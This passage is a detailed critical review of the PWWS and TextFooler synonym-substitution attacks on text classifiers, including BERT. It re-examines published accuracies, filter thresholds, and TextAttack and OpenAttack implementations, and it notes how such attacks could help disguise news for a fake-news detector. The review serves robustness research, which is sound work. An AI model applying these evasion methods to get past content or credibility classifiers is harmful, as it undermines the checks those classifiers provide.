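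### What PWWS did to the classifiers of 2019

Ren and colleagues attacked six classifiers trained on three datasets: IMDB film reviews, AG's News (news articles on four topics) and Yahoo! Answers (questions and answers on ten topics). The char-CNN is a convolutional network that processes characters instead of words. The success rates below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Target model | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
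|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 93.6% | 3.81% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 97.6% | 3.38% |
| AG's News | Char-CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 37.2% | 18.93% |
| AG's News | WordCNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 37.4% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 42.4% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers | WordCNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 39.9% | 25.43% |

On film reviews, PWWS made the WordCNN and LSTM misclassify nearly every text by replacing fewer than 4% of the words, or about 12 in a review of average length by Ren and colleagues' count. On the topic datasets, it replaced between a sixth and a third of the words, but all four classifiers still got more than half of the texts right.

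Ren and colleagues note that the attack works less well with more than two classes but don't explain why. One likely reason is that a text classified by topic contains many words that indicate its label. The Yahoo! Answers text in their appendix names dozens of companies, cars and financial terms, and a classifier could recognise it as a business text from almost any of them. A film review may have only a few words that determine its label.

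The named-entity swap may also explain part of the gap. Film reviews often contain numerical ratings, which strongly indicate the reviewer's opinion, and the swap lets the attack change them. The paper gives no results without this swap, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the swap rather than the synonyms.

The paper's introduction says that PWWS reduced accuracy by up to 84.03%, but the largest drop in its results is 82.86 percentage points, for the LSTM on IMDB. That is a relative drop of 97.6%, so the 84.03% figure doesn't match the results as either an absolute or a relative drop.

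Ren and colleagues tested PWWS only on convolutional networks and LSTMs, some of them very small. The LSTM for IMDB, for example, had 64 units in each direction. We can't infer from these results how well PWWS would work against BERT, which was probably exposed to rare synonyms in many more contexts during its training on unlabelled text.

### A one-word success that changes the rating

To show how few words PWWS needs to replace, Ren and colleagues compare several attacks on the same negative review, which gives a film 1/10 and calls it "a huge no-no". PWWS replaced one word, and the WordCNN went from 82.77% confidence in "negative" to 89.77% confidence in "positive". The other attacks each replaced more than a dozen words before the label changed.

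PWWS treated the rating, "1/10", as a named entity and swapped in 7, the most frequent number in positive reviews. The paper prints the 7 beside "1/10", so it isn't clear whether the altered text gives the film "7/10" or just "7". Either way, the lowest possible rating became a fairly good one. The reviewer then explains that 1/10 "was the lowest", which no longer makes sense.

Replacing 1/10 with 7 breaks the requirement that an adversarial text keep its meaning, and a classifier should become less sure that a review is negative when its rating goes up. The example still shows a weakness in the WordCNN, which relied so heavily on one number that it ignored the rest of the review. The rest is plainly hostile, and most readers would probably still call the review negative. But PWWS is supposed to show that a change of wording can fool a classifier while preserving the meaning, and this example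 doesn't show that.

Another example from the same appendix is better evidence against the classifier. A reviewer writes that it took three attempts to get through a film, and PWWS changes "three" to "7". This alters the facts but makes the review even more negative. But the WordCNN switched from 69.54% "negative" to 79.15% "positive", apparently because it had learned to associate the number with praise in any context.

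A third example changes a horror film's age certificate from 18 to 7, which alters a fact about the film but not the reviewer's low opinion of it. Three of the five example reviews involve the number 7. The other two replace ordinary words, "great" with "big" and "fantastic" with "tremendous". "Tremendous" is still praise, but "a big show" conveys less about quality than "a great show".

Many of the published one-word successes also involve a classifier that was unsure before the attack. The WordCNN gave the "great show" review only a 59.56% probability of being positive, so the attack had to lower it by less than ten points to change the prediction. For four of the news examples, the char-CNN gave the correct topic a probability below 46% before any change. These examples don't show that one swap is enough for a typical text.

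### What TextAttack and OpenAttack changed

Later researchers often run PWWS from a library instead of using Ren and colleagues' code. The TextAttack library includes what is described as an implementation of PWWS, but it differs from the original in several ways that affect the results.

The library's version has no named-entity swap because, according to the documentation, the swap needs the full dataset and its true labels in advance. The attack therefore can't change a rating of 1/10 to 7/10 by picking a number from positive reviews. Leaving out the swap removes the most questionable substitutes, but also one of the attack's most effective tools on film reviews. The library also leaves stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") unchanged, which Ren and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require.

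TextAttack uses the original text to decide the order in which to replace words, but it chooses the substitutes again during the attack. At each word, it takes the substitute with the best score in the current text, following the general procedure Yoo and colleagues describe for ranking attacks. In the invented example above, it would replace "brilliant" with "bright" once "film" had become "picture". This takes more queries, but each substitute fits the text as it stands at that step. The final text can also depend on the order in which words are replaced.

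The ranking itself is also slightly different. In TextAttack's code, a variable named `delta_ps` is supposed to hold the largest change each word's substitutes cause. The value it stores is the altered text's score, which is one minus the true label's probability, without subtracting the original text's score. The importance score is therefore

$$H_i' = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \big(\Delta P_i^* + 1 - F_Y(X)\big)$$

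The code leaves out the same subtraction when it measures saliency, but this doesn't change the softmax weights, because every saliency value rises by the same amount. It does matter for $\Delta P^*$, because adding the same amount to every value makes their ratios smaller, which gives saliency more influence.

Suppose the classifier starts at 0.90. One word has a saliency of 0.40 and a $\Delta P^*$ of 0.05, and another has a saliency of 0.05 and a $\Delta P^*$ of 0.10. The published formula ranks the second word first. TextAttack adds 0.10 to both $\Delta P^*$ values, which makes them 0.15 and 0.20. The softmax gives the first word 1.42 times the weight of the second, which is now enough to rank it first.

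If the classifier starts at 0.99, TextAttack adds only 0.01 and the order stays the same as in the paper. The discrepancy matters most for texts the classifier was unsure about, and more often when there are many classes. The attack also doesn't have to lower the classifier's confidence as much on these texts, so the effect on the success rate may be small, but we can't tell from the formula.

OpenAttack's PWWS is even more adjustable. It accepts any source of substitutes, any unknown token and any list of words to leave unchanged, according to OpenAttack's *Attackers API*. Two experiments that report results for "PWWS" may therefore have searched different sets of altered texts. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* avoids this problem by running its own search method on the same WordNet synonym sets as PWWS, so differences in results come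 from the search method rather than the choice of synonyms.

### Later versions with other substitutes

Because the ranking formula uses only probabilities, it works with any kind of substitute. Two attacks on Tibetan text use it unchanged. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) applies it to syllables. *TSCheater* (2024) applies it to syllables or words and uses visually similar substitutes. The limit on saliency's influence also applies to both attacks, since it depends only on the softmax.

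PWWS chooses the most damaging synonym as $w^*$. Waghela, Rakshit and Sen (2024), in *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models*, instead use BERT to find which of PWWS's candidates best fit the context. They then choose the one that keeps the altered text most similar to the original, as measured by cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction).

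Waghela and colleagues report that their attack is stronger than PWWS, even though the most similar substitute will often barely affect the classifier. The WordCNN's after-attack accuracy on AG's News is 50.45% with their method and 56.72% with PWWS, and the perturbation rate is slightly lower, at 16.24% against 16.76%. They say that the attack also adjusts its saliency weighting to favour similar texts, but they give no formula, so it is hard to tell what could have produced the improvement.

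There are other reasons for caution. They say PWWS picks substitutes at random according to probability weights and may use antonyms, but the published algorithm does neither. They also report about 120 queries per text for both short film-review sentences and full IMDB reviews, although measuring saliency alone should take more than 200 queries for an average IMDB review.

Their method did succeed against newer models. On 200 texts for each model, its success rate ranged from 42.5% against ALBERT (a smaller variant of BERT) to 95.5% against RoBERTa, both on IMDB. They don't report PWWS's results on these models, so we can't tell from these figures whether the extra checks helped. The checks don't guarantee that the meaning survives. One of their published successes changes the actor's name "The Rock" to "the careen", because "rock" and "careen" can both mean to sway, and turns the "new Conan"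 into the "raw Conan".

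## TextFooler: from ranked words to accepted substitutes

PWWS chooses every substitute before it makes its first swap. TextFooler chooses them one at a time, as it reaches each word in the ranking. It collects the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, discards those that fail checks on grammar and meaning, and queries the target model with the rest. The replacement stage that Jin and colleagues published works like this:

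```
for each word in the ranking that is not a stop word:
    list its 50 nearest neighbours, minus any below a similarity cut-off
    drop the neighbours with a different part of speech
    put each remaining neighbour into the current text
    drop those that change the text's sentence vector too much
    query the target model with the rest
    if any of them changes the predicted label:
        keep the one most similar to the original text: stop (success)
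    otherwise find the one that gives the true label the lowest probability
        keep it only if that probability is lower than before the swap
stop (failure)
```

The filters run on the attacker's computer. The attacker queries the classifier only with candidates that pass all of them, so a word takes at most 50 queries.

### Filtering the candidates

Jin and colleagues remove stop words from the ranking to protect the grammar, since replacing "the" or "when" would usually break a sentence. The TextAttack library's ready-made version of the attack uses a stop-word list taken from TextFooler's public code. The list includes negation words such as "not", "no", "never" and "nothing", so the attack does not replace them, however much they matter to the classifier. It also includes a few words with more content, such as "empty" and "hundred".

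For each remaining word, TextFooler looks up the nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. Counter-fitting takes pretrained word vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, then moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart while trying to leave the rest of the space largely unchanged. In ordinary embeddings, "good" might have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "bad" and only 0.6 with "great", so an attack with a cut-off of 0.7 would accept "bad" as a substitute and reject "great". After counter-fitting, the similarities might be 0.1 and 0.9, and the attack would accept "great" and reject "bad".

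Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News articles, listed the 30 nearest neighbours of each, and compared those neighbours with WordNet.

| Type of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense the text uses | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
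| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting kept the antonyms out, but only about one neighbour in 25 was a WordNet synonym, and most of those synonyms matched the wrong sense of the word. This test is strict because WordNet's synonym sets are small. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", the only other word in the set is "commend". Some of the 27 remaining neighbours may therefore be acceptable substitutes. Chiang and Lee describe most of them as unrelated, but didn't ask human judges to rate them.

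The part-of-speech filter is meant to keep the sentence grammatical. Jin and colleagues tag the words with spaCy, a language-processing library, and keep only candidates with the same part of speech as the original. TextAttack's recipe also lets nouns replace verbs and verbs replace nouns.

The last filter uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns text into a single vector. TextFooler encodes the text before and after the swap and rejects the candidate if the two vectors are too far apart. According to Chiang and Lee, it encodes only the swapped word and the seven words on either side. This makes the check stricter for long texts, since one new word among 15 shifts the vector more than one among 215.

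### Choosing among the candidates that pass

TextFooler chooses a substitute by one of two rules, depending on whether any remaining candidate changes the target model's predicted label. If at least one does, the attack has succeeded and there is no need to lower the true label's probability further, so TextFooler picks the label-changing candidate that keeps the text most similar to the original.

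If no candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that lowers the true label's probability most. Similarity doesn't affect this choice among candidates that passed the filter. In a successful attack that replaces three words, TextFooler therefore chooses the first two substitutes for how much they lower that probability, and only the third for its similarity.

The attack makes a swap only if it lowers the true label's probability, but any decrease is enough. A swap that takes the probability from 0.580 to 0.579 stays in the text, even though it brings the attack hardly any closer to success. If the attack reaches the end of the list without flipping the label, it returns nothing.

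### A full attack on one short review

The following example uses invented probabilities. The review is "a clumsy thriller that wastes its talented cast", and the target model gives the true label, negative, a probability of 0.94. TextFooler ranks "wastes" first and "clumsy" second. "Talented" comes last, because deleting praise makes the review sound more negative.

| Word reached | Importance score | Candidates that pass the filters, with the negative label's probability | Result |
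|---|---|---|---|
| wastes | 0.41 | squanders 0.88, misuses 0.85, expends 0.71 | replaced with "expends" |
| clumsy | 0.30 | inept 0.75, awkward 0.66, ungainly 0.58 | replaced with "ungainly" |
| that | 0.05 | none, as it is a stop word | skipped |
| cast | 0.03 | casting 0.60 | unchanged |
| thriller | 0.02 | suspense 0.41, chiller 0.47 | replaced with "chiller" |

TextFooler replaces "wastes" with "expends" rather than "squanders", the best synonym here, because "expends" lowers the probability of the negative label more. At "cast", the only candidate would raise that probability from 0.58 to 0.60, so the attack leaves the word unchanged. At "thriller", both candidates push the probability below 0.5 and flip the label to positive. "Suspense" lowers it further, but "chiller" keeps the text closer to the original, so the attack picks "chiller" and stops.

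The result is "a ungainly chiller that expends its talented cast". The first word should now be "an", but the attack can't change "a" because it is a stop word. The attack used 18 queries: one for the original text, eight to score the words and nine to test substitutes. It never looked for a substitute for "talented".

PWWS would also have tested the substitutes for "talented", and it would have chosen the replacement for "clumsy" while "wastes" was still in the text. If it reached "cast", it would insert "casting" and undo some of the attack's progress.

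Choosing substitutes during the attack doesn't increase the number of queries TextFooler needs. It visits each word once, so it tests each candidate at most once, and it tests none for words it never reaches. PWWS tests every candidate, so TextFooler would need no more queries than PWWS if both had the same candidates. In practice, TextFooler's lists of up to 50 neighbours can be much longer than WordNet's synonym lists.

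Unlike PWWS, TextFooler doesn't rank a word higher for having a damaging substitute. In the example, it reaches "thriller" only after two swaps and a failed attempt on "cast", although replacing "thriller" with "chiller" might have done a lot of damage at the start.

### The word-similarity threshold

Jin and colleagues report a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7 between a word and its substitute. They say this threshold and the limit of 50 neighbours balance the variety of the candidates against their closeness in meaning. TextAttack's developers dispute the figure in a comment in the library's recipe, saying that their analysis of the released code and some experiments show the threshold was 0.5.

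Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also give 0.5 in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Several of them wrote TextAttack, so this isn't independent confirmation. Still, they had examined the code closely enough to reimplement the attack, and a setting in released code can easily differ from the one in the accompanying paper.

A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two word vectors, and 0.5 allows up to 60 degrees. Lowering the threshold adds candidates only for words with fewer than 50 neighbours above 0.7, because the limit of 50 still applies. When a word has few close neighbours, the attack would otherwise have little or nothing to try, but a distant neighbour is also most likely to be a poor synonym.

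### A missing division by π

The paper describes the sentence check as a minimum cosine similarity, $\epsilon$, but never gives its value. TextAttack's authors report that the code uses a threshold of 0.5 and measures similarity by the angle $\theta$ between the two sentence vectors. Angular similarity is normally defined as $1 - \theta/\pi$, which runs from 1 for vectors that point in the same direction to 0 for vectors that point in opposite directions. According to TextAttack's authors, TextFooler's code leaves out the division by $\pi$ and requires

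$$1 - \theta \geq 0.5$$

with the angle in radians. The "0.5" could therefore mean three quite different things:

| Meaning of the 0.5 threshold | Largest angle allowed | Lowest cosine similarity allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \theta \geq 0.5$, as in the code | 28.6° | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 |
| $1 - \theta/\pi \geq 0.5$ | 90° | 0 |

The mistake made the filter much stricter. If the code had divided by $\pi$ and kept the threshold at 0.5, the filter would have accepted any text whose vector was within 90° of the previous text's vector, and so rejected almost nothing. TextAttack's recipe uses the correct formula but raises the threshold to $1 - 0.5/\pi$, about 0.841, to reproduce the code's behaviour.

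Anyone reimplementing TextFooler from the paper has to guess this value, and a reader who hears that the threshold is 0.5 could easily build a much looser attack. OpenAttack uses a default sentence similarity threshold of 0.5 and a window of 15 words, but its documentation doesn't specify the similarity formula. OpenAttack also sets a minimum importance score for attacking a word. The default of −1 excludes practically nothing, because deleting a word can't raise a probability by more than 1.

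TextAttack's recipe has another exception that isn't in the paper: it skips the sentence check when the text is shorter than the 15-word window. The eight-word review above would get no sentence check, and neither would many of the one-sentence reviews in MR, which average 20 words. In a real example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a 13-word sentence about a film that offered "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one about a film that offered "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

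### Similar to which text?

The paper is also inconsistent about which text the altered one must resemble. In the prose, Jin and colleagues compare it with the source text, but in the pseudocode they compare it with the current text, which already contains the earlier swaps. The source and current texts are the same before the first swap, but after that, comparing with the current text lets the meaning drift from the source.

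Consider a review that begins "a warm comedy about loving families". The similarities below are invented, and the filter requires at least 0.88.

| Text after each swap | Similarity to the previous version | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| a hot comedy about loving families | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| a hot comedy about amorous families | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| a hot comedy about amorous households | 0.92 | 0.78 |

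All three swaps pass if the filter compares each text with the previous version, but the second fails if the filter compares each text with the original, and the attack then has to look for a substitute other than "amorous". No single swap changes the meaning drastically, but after all three the text describes a very different comedy.

Each swap can turn the sentence vector by up to 28.6 degrees. In the worst case, every swap turns it in the same direction, and three swaps turn it by 85.9 degrees, which leaves a cosine similarity to the original of only 0.07. If each swap instead turned it at right angles to the path so far, the similarity after three would be $0.878^3$, or 0.68, still far below the 0.88 that the filter requires of each swap.

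A third possibility, based on a literal reading of the prose, is that TextFooler puts each candidate into the original sentence and leaves all the other words unchanged. The filter would then compare the original with "a warm comedy about loving households", which differs by one word. That wouldn't prevent drift either, because no comparison would include more than one swap.

The pseudocode is probably closer to what the attack did. *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper, also compares the new text with the current one, and uses the same comparison to choose among candidates that flip the label. The published version bases that final choice on similarity to the original text. TextAttack's recipe also turns off its comparison with the original.

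In the published SNLI results, the texts that fooled BERT had an average similarity of 0.45 to the originals. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so a 15-word window covers them completely. If the filter had compared each altered text with the original and allowed an angle of at most 28.6 degrees between them, the average cosine similarity would have been at least 0.88. Even if the reported scores use the code's own $1 - \theta$ scale, the average would have been at least 0.5. So if TextAttack is right about the threshold, the filter either compared each text with the previous version or didn't apply to texts this short.

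The draft may also explain why the released code scores words by masking them, although the published paper describes deletion. In the draft, a word's score is the effect of replacing it with the unknown token, and the code may have kept that method. TextAttack's recipe uses deletion, even though the library's notes on its ranking search associate masking with TextFooler.

### What the sentence filter prevents

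Jin and colleagues tested the sentence filter by removing it and attacking BERT again. In each pair below, the first number is with the filter and the second is without it.

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy | Perturbation rate | Queries | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% / 6.2% | 16.7% / 14.8% | 166 / 131 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% / 11.2% | 6.1% / 4.0% | 1,134 / 884 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
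| SNLI | 4.0% / 3.6% | 18.5% / 18.3% | 60 / 57 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
| MultiNLI | 9.6% / 7.9% | 15.2% / 14.5% | 78 / 70 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

Removing the filter made the attack slightly stronger on every dataset. On MR, the filter prevented the misclassification of only 53 of the 860 reviews that BERT originally classified correctly. On IMDB, removing the filter raised the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 87.7%.

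The number of queries fell even though more candidates per word reached the target model. With more candidates to choose from, the attack found damaging substitutes sooner and visited fewer words, which also explains the lower perturbation rate. A low perturbation rate can therefore indicate bad substitutes, since a single substitute that changes the meaning may flip the label.

Two examples show the kind of substitute the semantic similarity filter is supposed to reject. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the filter and with "mise" when it didn't. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't. "Diction" is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter should already have removed it. The version that passed all the filters, "their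 computer animated face are very affective", isn't good either.

The filter made the least difference on the two entailment datasets. Jin and colleagues attribute the small change in similarity to the sentence encoder, which they say is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words. But an insensitive encoder should give high similarity scores, and the scores on SNLI are the lowest in the table. TextAttack's exception for short texts suggests a simpler explanation, that the filter was mostly switched off for these hypotheses. The Melrose example counts against this, because it has only eight words and the filter seems to have changed the result. But it may be an excerpt from a longer review, or the difference may come from the final choice among candidates that flip the label, which also depends on similarity.

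Even when the filter applies, the encoder's similarity score is a poor measure of whether a swap preserves meaning. Chiang and Lee took AG's News articles that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed with substitutes of a known type. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words left the average at roughly 0.80 or higher. If TextFooler compares each text with the previous version, its check covers only one new word at a time, so a single random word might often pass.

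TextFooler therefore relies on its word vectors to keep antonyms out, and they do that well. When Chiang and Lee used word similarity alone to separate synonyms in the right sense from antonyms, they scored 0.980 on a scale where 1 is perfect and they treat 0.5 as chance. The score was only 0.627 for separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong sense. So neither of TextFooler's similarity checks is much use against a substitute that would fit only in a different sentence.

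### Three kinds of error

Jin and colleagues list three kinds of error in their adversarial texts. They don't report how often each occurs, but their examples show which filters failed.

TextFooler can choose a substitute that fits the wrong sense of a word. For example, it changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is related to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but here "show" means display. The embeddings don't separate these senses because each word has one vector for all of them. Both words are verbs, so the part-of-speech filter accepts the swap. Only the sentence filter takes context into account, but under TextAttack's rule this nine-word sentence is too short to be checked.

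Jin and colleagues also report frequent grammatical errors. In one example, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They note that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, so a noun can pass the part-of-speech check as its replacement. TextAttack's recipe would allow this swap even if both words were tagged correctly, because it lets nouns replace verbs.

It is hard to tell from the paper how much these errors bothered readers. Human judges rated the grammar of altered MR reviews at 4.01 out of 5 and altered SNLI sentences at 4.27, not far below the originals. In the earlier draft, Jin and colleagues reported scores of only 3.31 and 3.91 for the altered texts. The after-attack accuracies for the two models involved are identical in both versions, so the attack probably hadn't changed. The judges or the rating procedure may have changed, but the published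 paper doesn't mention the earlier scores.

The third kind is a change of content that matters for the task. For example, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral, because the kid might be a boy. A classifier that switches from entailment to neutral is then correct, but the attack counts as a success.

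The same swap would usually leave a review's sentiment unchanged, because sentiment rarely depends on whether a film is about a kid or a girl. An entailment label is more likely to change, because replacing a word in the hypothesis with a narrower one can add a claim that the premise doesn't support. All of TextFooler's filters could still accept the swap, since "kid" and "girl" are both nouns with related meanings and the two sentences differ by only one word.

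## How far accuracy fell on BERT and on later classifiers

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of seven datasets. Five are for classification: the MR, IMDB and Yelp reviews, AG's News, and Fake News (articles labelled real or fake). The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, are for entailment. They trained BERT and two older models on each dataset. The older models were a WordCNN and an LSTM for classification, and InferSent and ESIM, which are designed for sentence pairs, for entailment.

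The table gives the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the two accuracies. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of writing as the training data ("matched") and one with other kinds ("mismatched").

| Dataset | Labels | Average words | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate | Perturbation rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
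| IMDB | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 2 | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 3 | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 3 | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 3 | 12 | 82.1% | 8.3% | 89.9% | 14.6% | 86 |

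An after-attack accuracy of around 12%, measured on 1,000 texts, has a margin of error of about two points. BERT clearly did worse on Yelp than on MR, IMDB or AG's News, but the differences among those three could be due to chance.

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT on MR and attacked it on 1,000 reviews with TextAttack's version of TextFooler. The attack succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews and replaced 18.9% of the words, both slightly higher than in the original results.

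### Where accuracy reached zero

TextFooler reduced the WordCNN's accuracy on the 1,000 IMDB reviews from 89.2% to zero. The LSTM still classified three of the reviews correctly after the attack.

| After-attack accuracy | WordCNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.5% |
| IMDB | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Yelp | 1.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| AG's News | 1.5% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Fake News | 15.9% | 16.4% | 19.3% |

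The accuracy of the two older models fell to near zero on reviews and news topics, where all eight figures are below 4%. BERT's accuracy stayed above 10% on four of these five datasets, so "near zero" overstates the damage to it.

The introduction to the TextFooler paper says that accuracy fell below 10% for almost all models and tasks. In the paper's results, 18 of the 24 after-attack accuracies are below 10%, and four of the six exceptions are BERT's. The text also says that BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell from 95.6% to 6.8%, but the results table gives 97.0% and 6.6%. It says BERT's classification accuracy fell by a factor of five to seven, but on Yelp the factor is nearly 15. It also says the attack changed ten words or fewer per IMDB review, which matches the results only for the WordCNN. For BERT, the attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a 215-word review.

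The Fake News figures contain a stranger mismatch. Jin and colleagues report that all three models reached 99.9% accuracy on the full test set of about 2,000 articles, which allows about two errors each. But on 1,000 articles drawn from that set, BERT made 22 errors and the LSTM made 60 before any attack. These results can't both be right for the same models and texts. The discrepancy is small compared with a fall of almost 80 points, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences on this dataset.

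Jin and colleagues observe that models with higher original accuracy are generally harder to attack. BERT fits this pattern on all five classification datasets, where its after-attack accuracy was 3 to 14 points higher than that of the older models. The pattern doesn't hold on SNLI, where BERT had the highest original accuracy but its after-attack accuracy of 4.0% was between InferSent's 3.5% and ESIM's 5.1%.

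### Text length and the number of labels

A longer text gives the attacker more words to replace but also gives the classifier more evidence. For the WordCNN and LSTM, the first effect seems to have been stronger, because both were less accurate under attack on IMDB than on the much shorter MR reviews. BERT's accuracy under attack was about the same on both.

Length has a clearer effect on the perturbation rate. Multiplying each rate by the average text length gives about three replaced words in an MR review, 13 in an IMDB review and 104 in a fake-news article. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces, or very roughly 400 words, so the end of many fake-news articles can't have reached it. TextFooler keeps only swaps that lower the true label's probability, which a swap in the cut-off text can't do. Nearly all the replacements must therefore be in the part BERT received, where they would make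 up closer to a quarter of the words than the reported 11.7%.

TextFooler's results on AG's News suggest that extra labels don't protect a classifier, even though PWWS did much worse on topics than on film reviews. TextFooler cut a WordCNN's accuracy from 91.5% to 1.5%, while PWWS left a different WordCNN at 56.7%. The two experiments used different networks and samples, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 55 points. It is more likely that TextFooler did better because it has more candidates to try for each word. With enough candidates, an attack can succeed on a task with four labels, though it has to change more of the text. BERT's perturbation rate of 22.0% on AG's News is the highest in the table.

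### Short hypotheses

On SNLI, TextFooler needed to replace only one or two of about eight words. In the published examples, it changed the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. One premise describes two boys in soccer uniforms, and the hypothesis "The boys are in band uniforms" becomes "The boys are in band garment". Another describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball, and "The child is at the beach" becomes "The youngster is at the shore".

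All three replaced words, "uniforms", "child" and "beach", also appear in the premise. If BERT judged entailment partly by which words the two sentences share, replacing a shared word would remove some of the evidence it used. That would explain why a single synonym could have such a large effect, though two examples aren't enough to establish it. Some of these successful attacks may also not have caused errors, since a swap like "kid" to "girl" can change the correct label.

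### Real news is easier to disguise as fake

Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make a classifier label a real article as fake, but that the reverse was much harder. They call this difference intuitive and don't give separate figures for the two directions. It may be because awkward substitutes make an article look less professional, which pushes the label towards "fake" regardless of the article's content.

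This matters because someone spreading false stories only needs to get fake articles classified as real, which is the harder direction. BERT still classified 193 of the 1,000 articles correctly after the attack. If half the sample was fake and all 193 correctly classified articles were fake, the detector would still have caught 39% of the fake news. The overall accuracy of 19.3% would then understate its performance against someone spreading false stories by about half.

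### PWWS on BERT

Ren and colleagues didn't test PWWS on BERT. Later tests on BERT and similar models often use a library's version of PWWS, which has a different search space from the original. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, uses TextAttack's version, which keeps the WordNet synonyms but leaves out the named-entity swap. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, include PWWS among eight attacks on BERT and other models. Their code builds on OpenAttack, which lets the user choose the source of substitutes. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) uses PWWS to test defences for RoBERTa on AG's News.

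The original results don't reliably show how much these versions would lower BERT's accuracy. With only WordNet synonyms to try, PWWS would probably lower it less than TextFooler does.

### Texts that fool one model and not another

An attacker who can't query the target model could train a similar model, attack it, and hope the altered texts also fool the target. Jin and colleagues tested this by collecting the texts that had fooled each model and giving them to the other two.

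| Dataset | Texts altered to fool | Accuracy of the other models on those texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | LSTM | WordCNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

On IMDB, attacking BERT with reviews altered to fool a WordCNN would mostly fail. BERT's accuracy was 90.9% on normal reviews and 90.2% on altered reviews that had all fooled the WordCNN. The true drop may be slightly larger than this 0.7-point gap, because the WordCNN had classified all the original versions correctly, so they were probably easier than average for BERT too. Even so, TextFooler seems to find weaknesses specific to one model, which is expected because it tests every swap on that model and stops as soon as the label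 changes.

Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, where BERT fell from 89.4% to 59.3% on the texts that had fooled ESIM. Replacing one word in eight is a large change for any model. If a swap changed the correct label, a good model should change its answer too, but that would still count as transfer in this experiment.

The texts altered to fool BERT were clearly the most effective only against ESIM, so Jin and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that these texts transferred best. Texts altered to fool the LSTM lowered the WordCNN's accuracy more than those altered to fool BERT did, and texts altered to fool ESIM likewise lowered InferSent's accuracy more.

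Ren and colleagues ran a similar test with PWWS, altering IMDB reviews to fool one WordCNN and then trying them on a WordCNN with an extra layer, a WordCNN with pretrained embeddings, and a bidirectional LSTM. The PWWS texts transferred slightly less well than some other attacks' texts to the WordCNN with an extra layer and to the LSTM. But PWWS had replaced under 4% of the words, far fewer than most of the other attacks. When Ren and colleagues made every attack replace 10% of the words, PWWS transferred best. An attacker who wants texts that transfer should therefore keep replacing words after the first model's label has changed, though this alters more of the original.

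### RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a larger embedding model

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextAttack's version of TextFooler, with default settings, on complete test sets instead of samples. They attacked BERT (109 million parameters), RoBERTa (124 million), DeBERTa-v3 (184 million) and BGE-M3 (567 million), a newer text-embedding model. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT that handles word positions differently. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the attack, with no defence.

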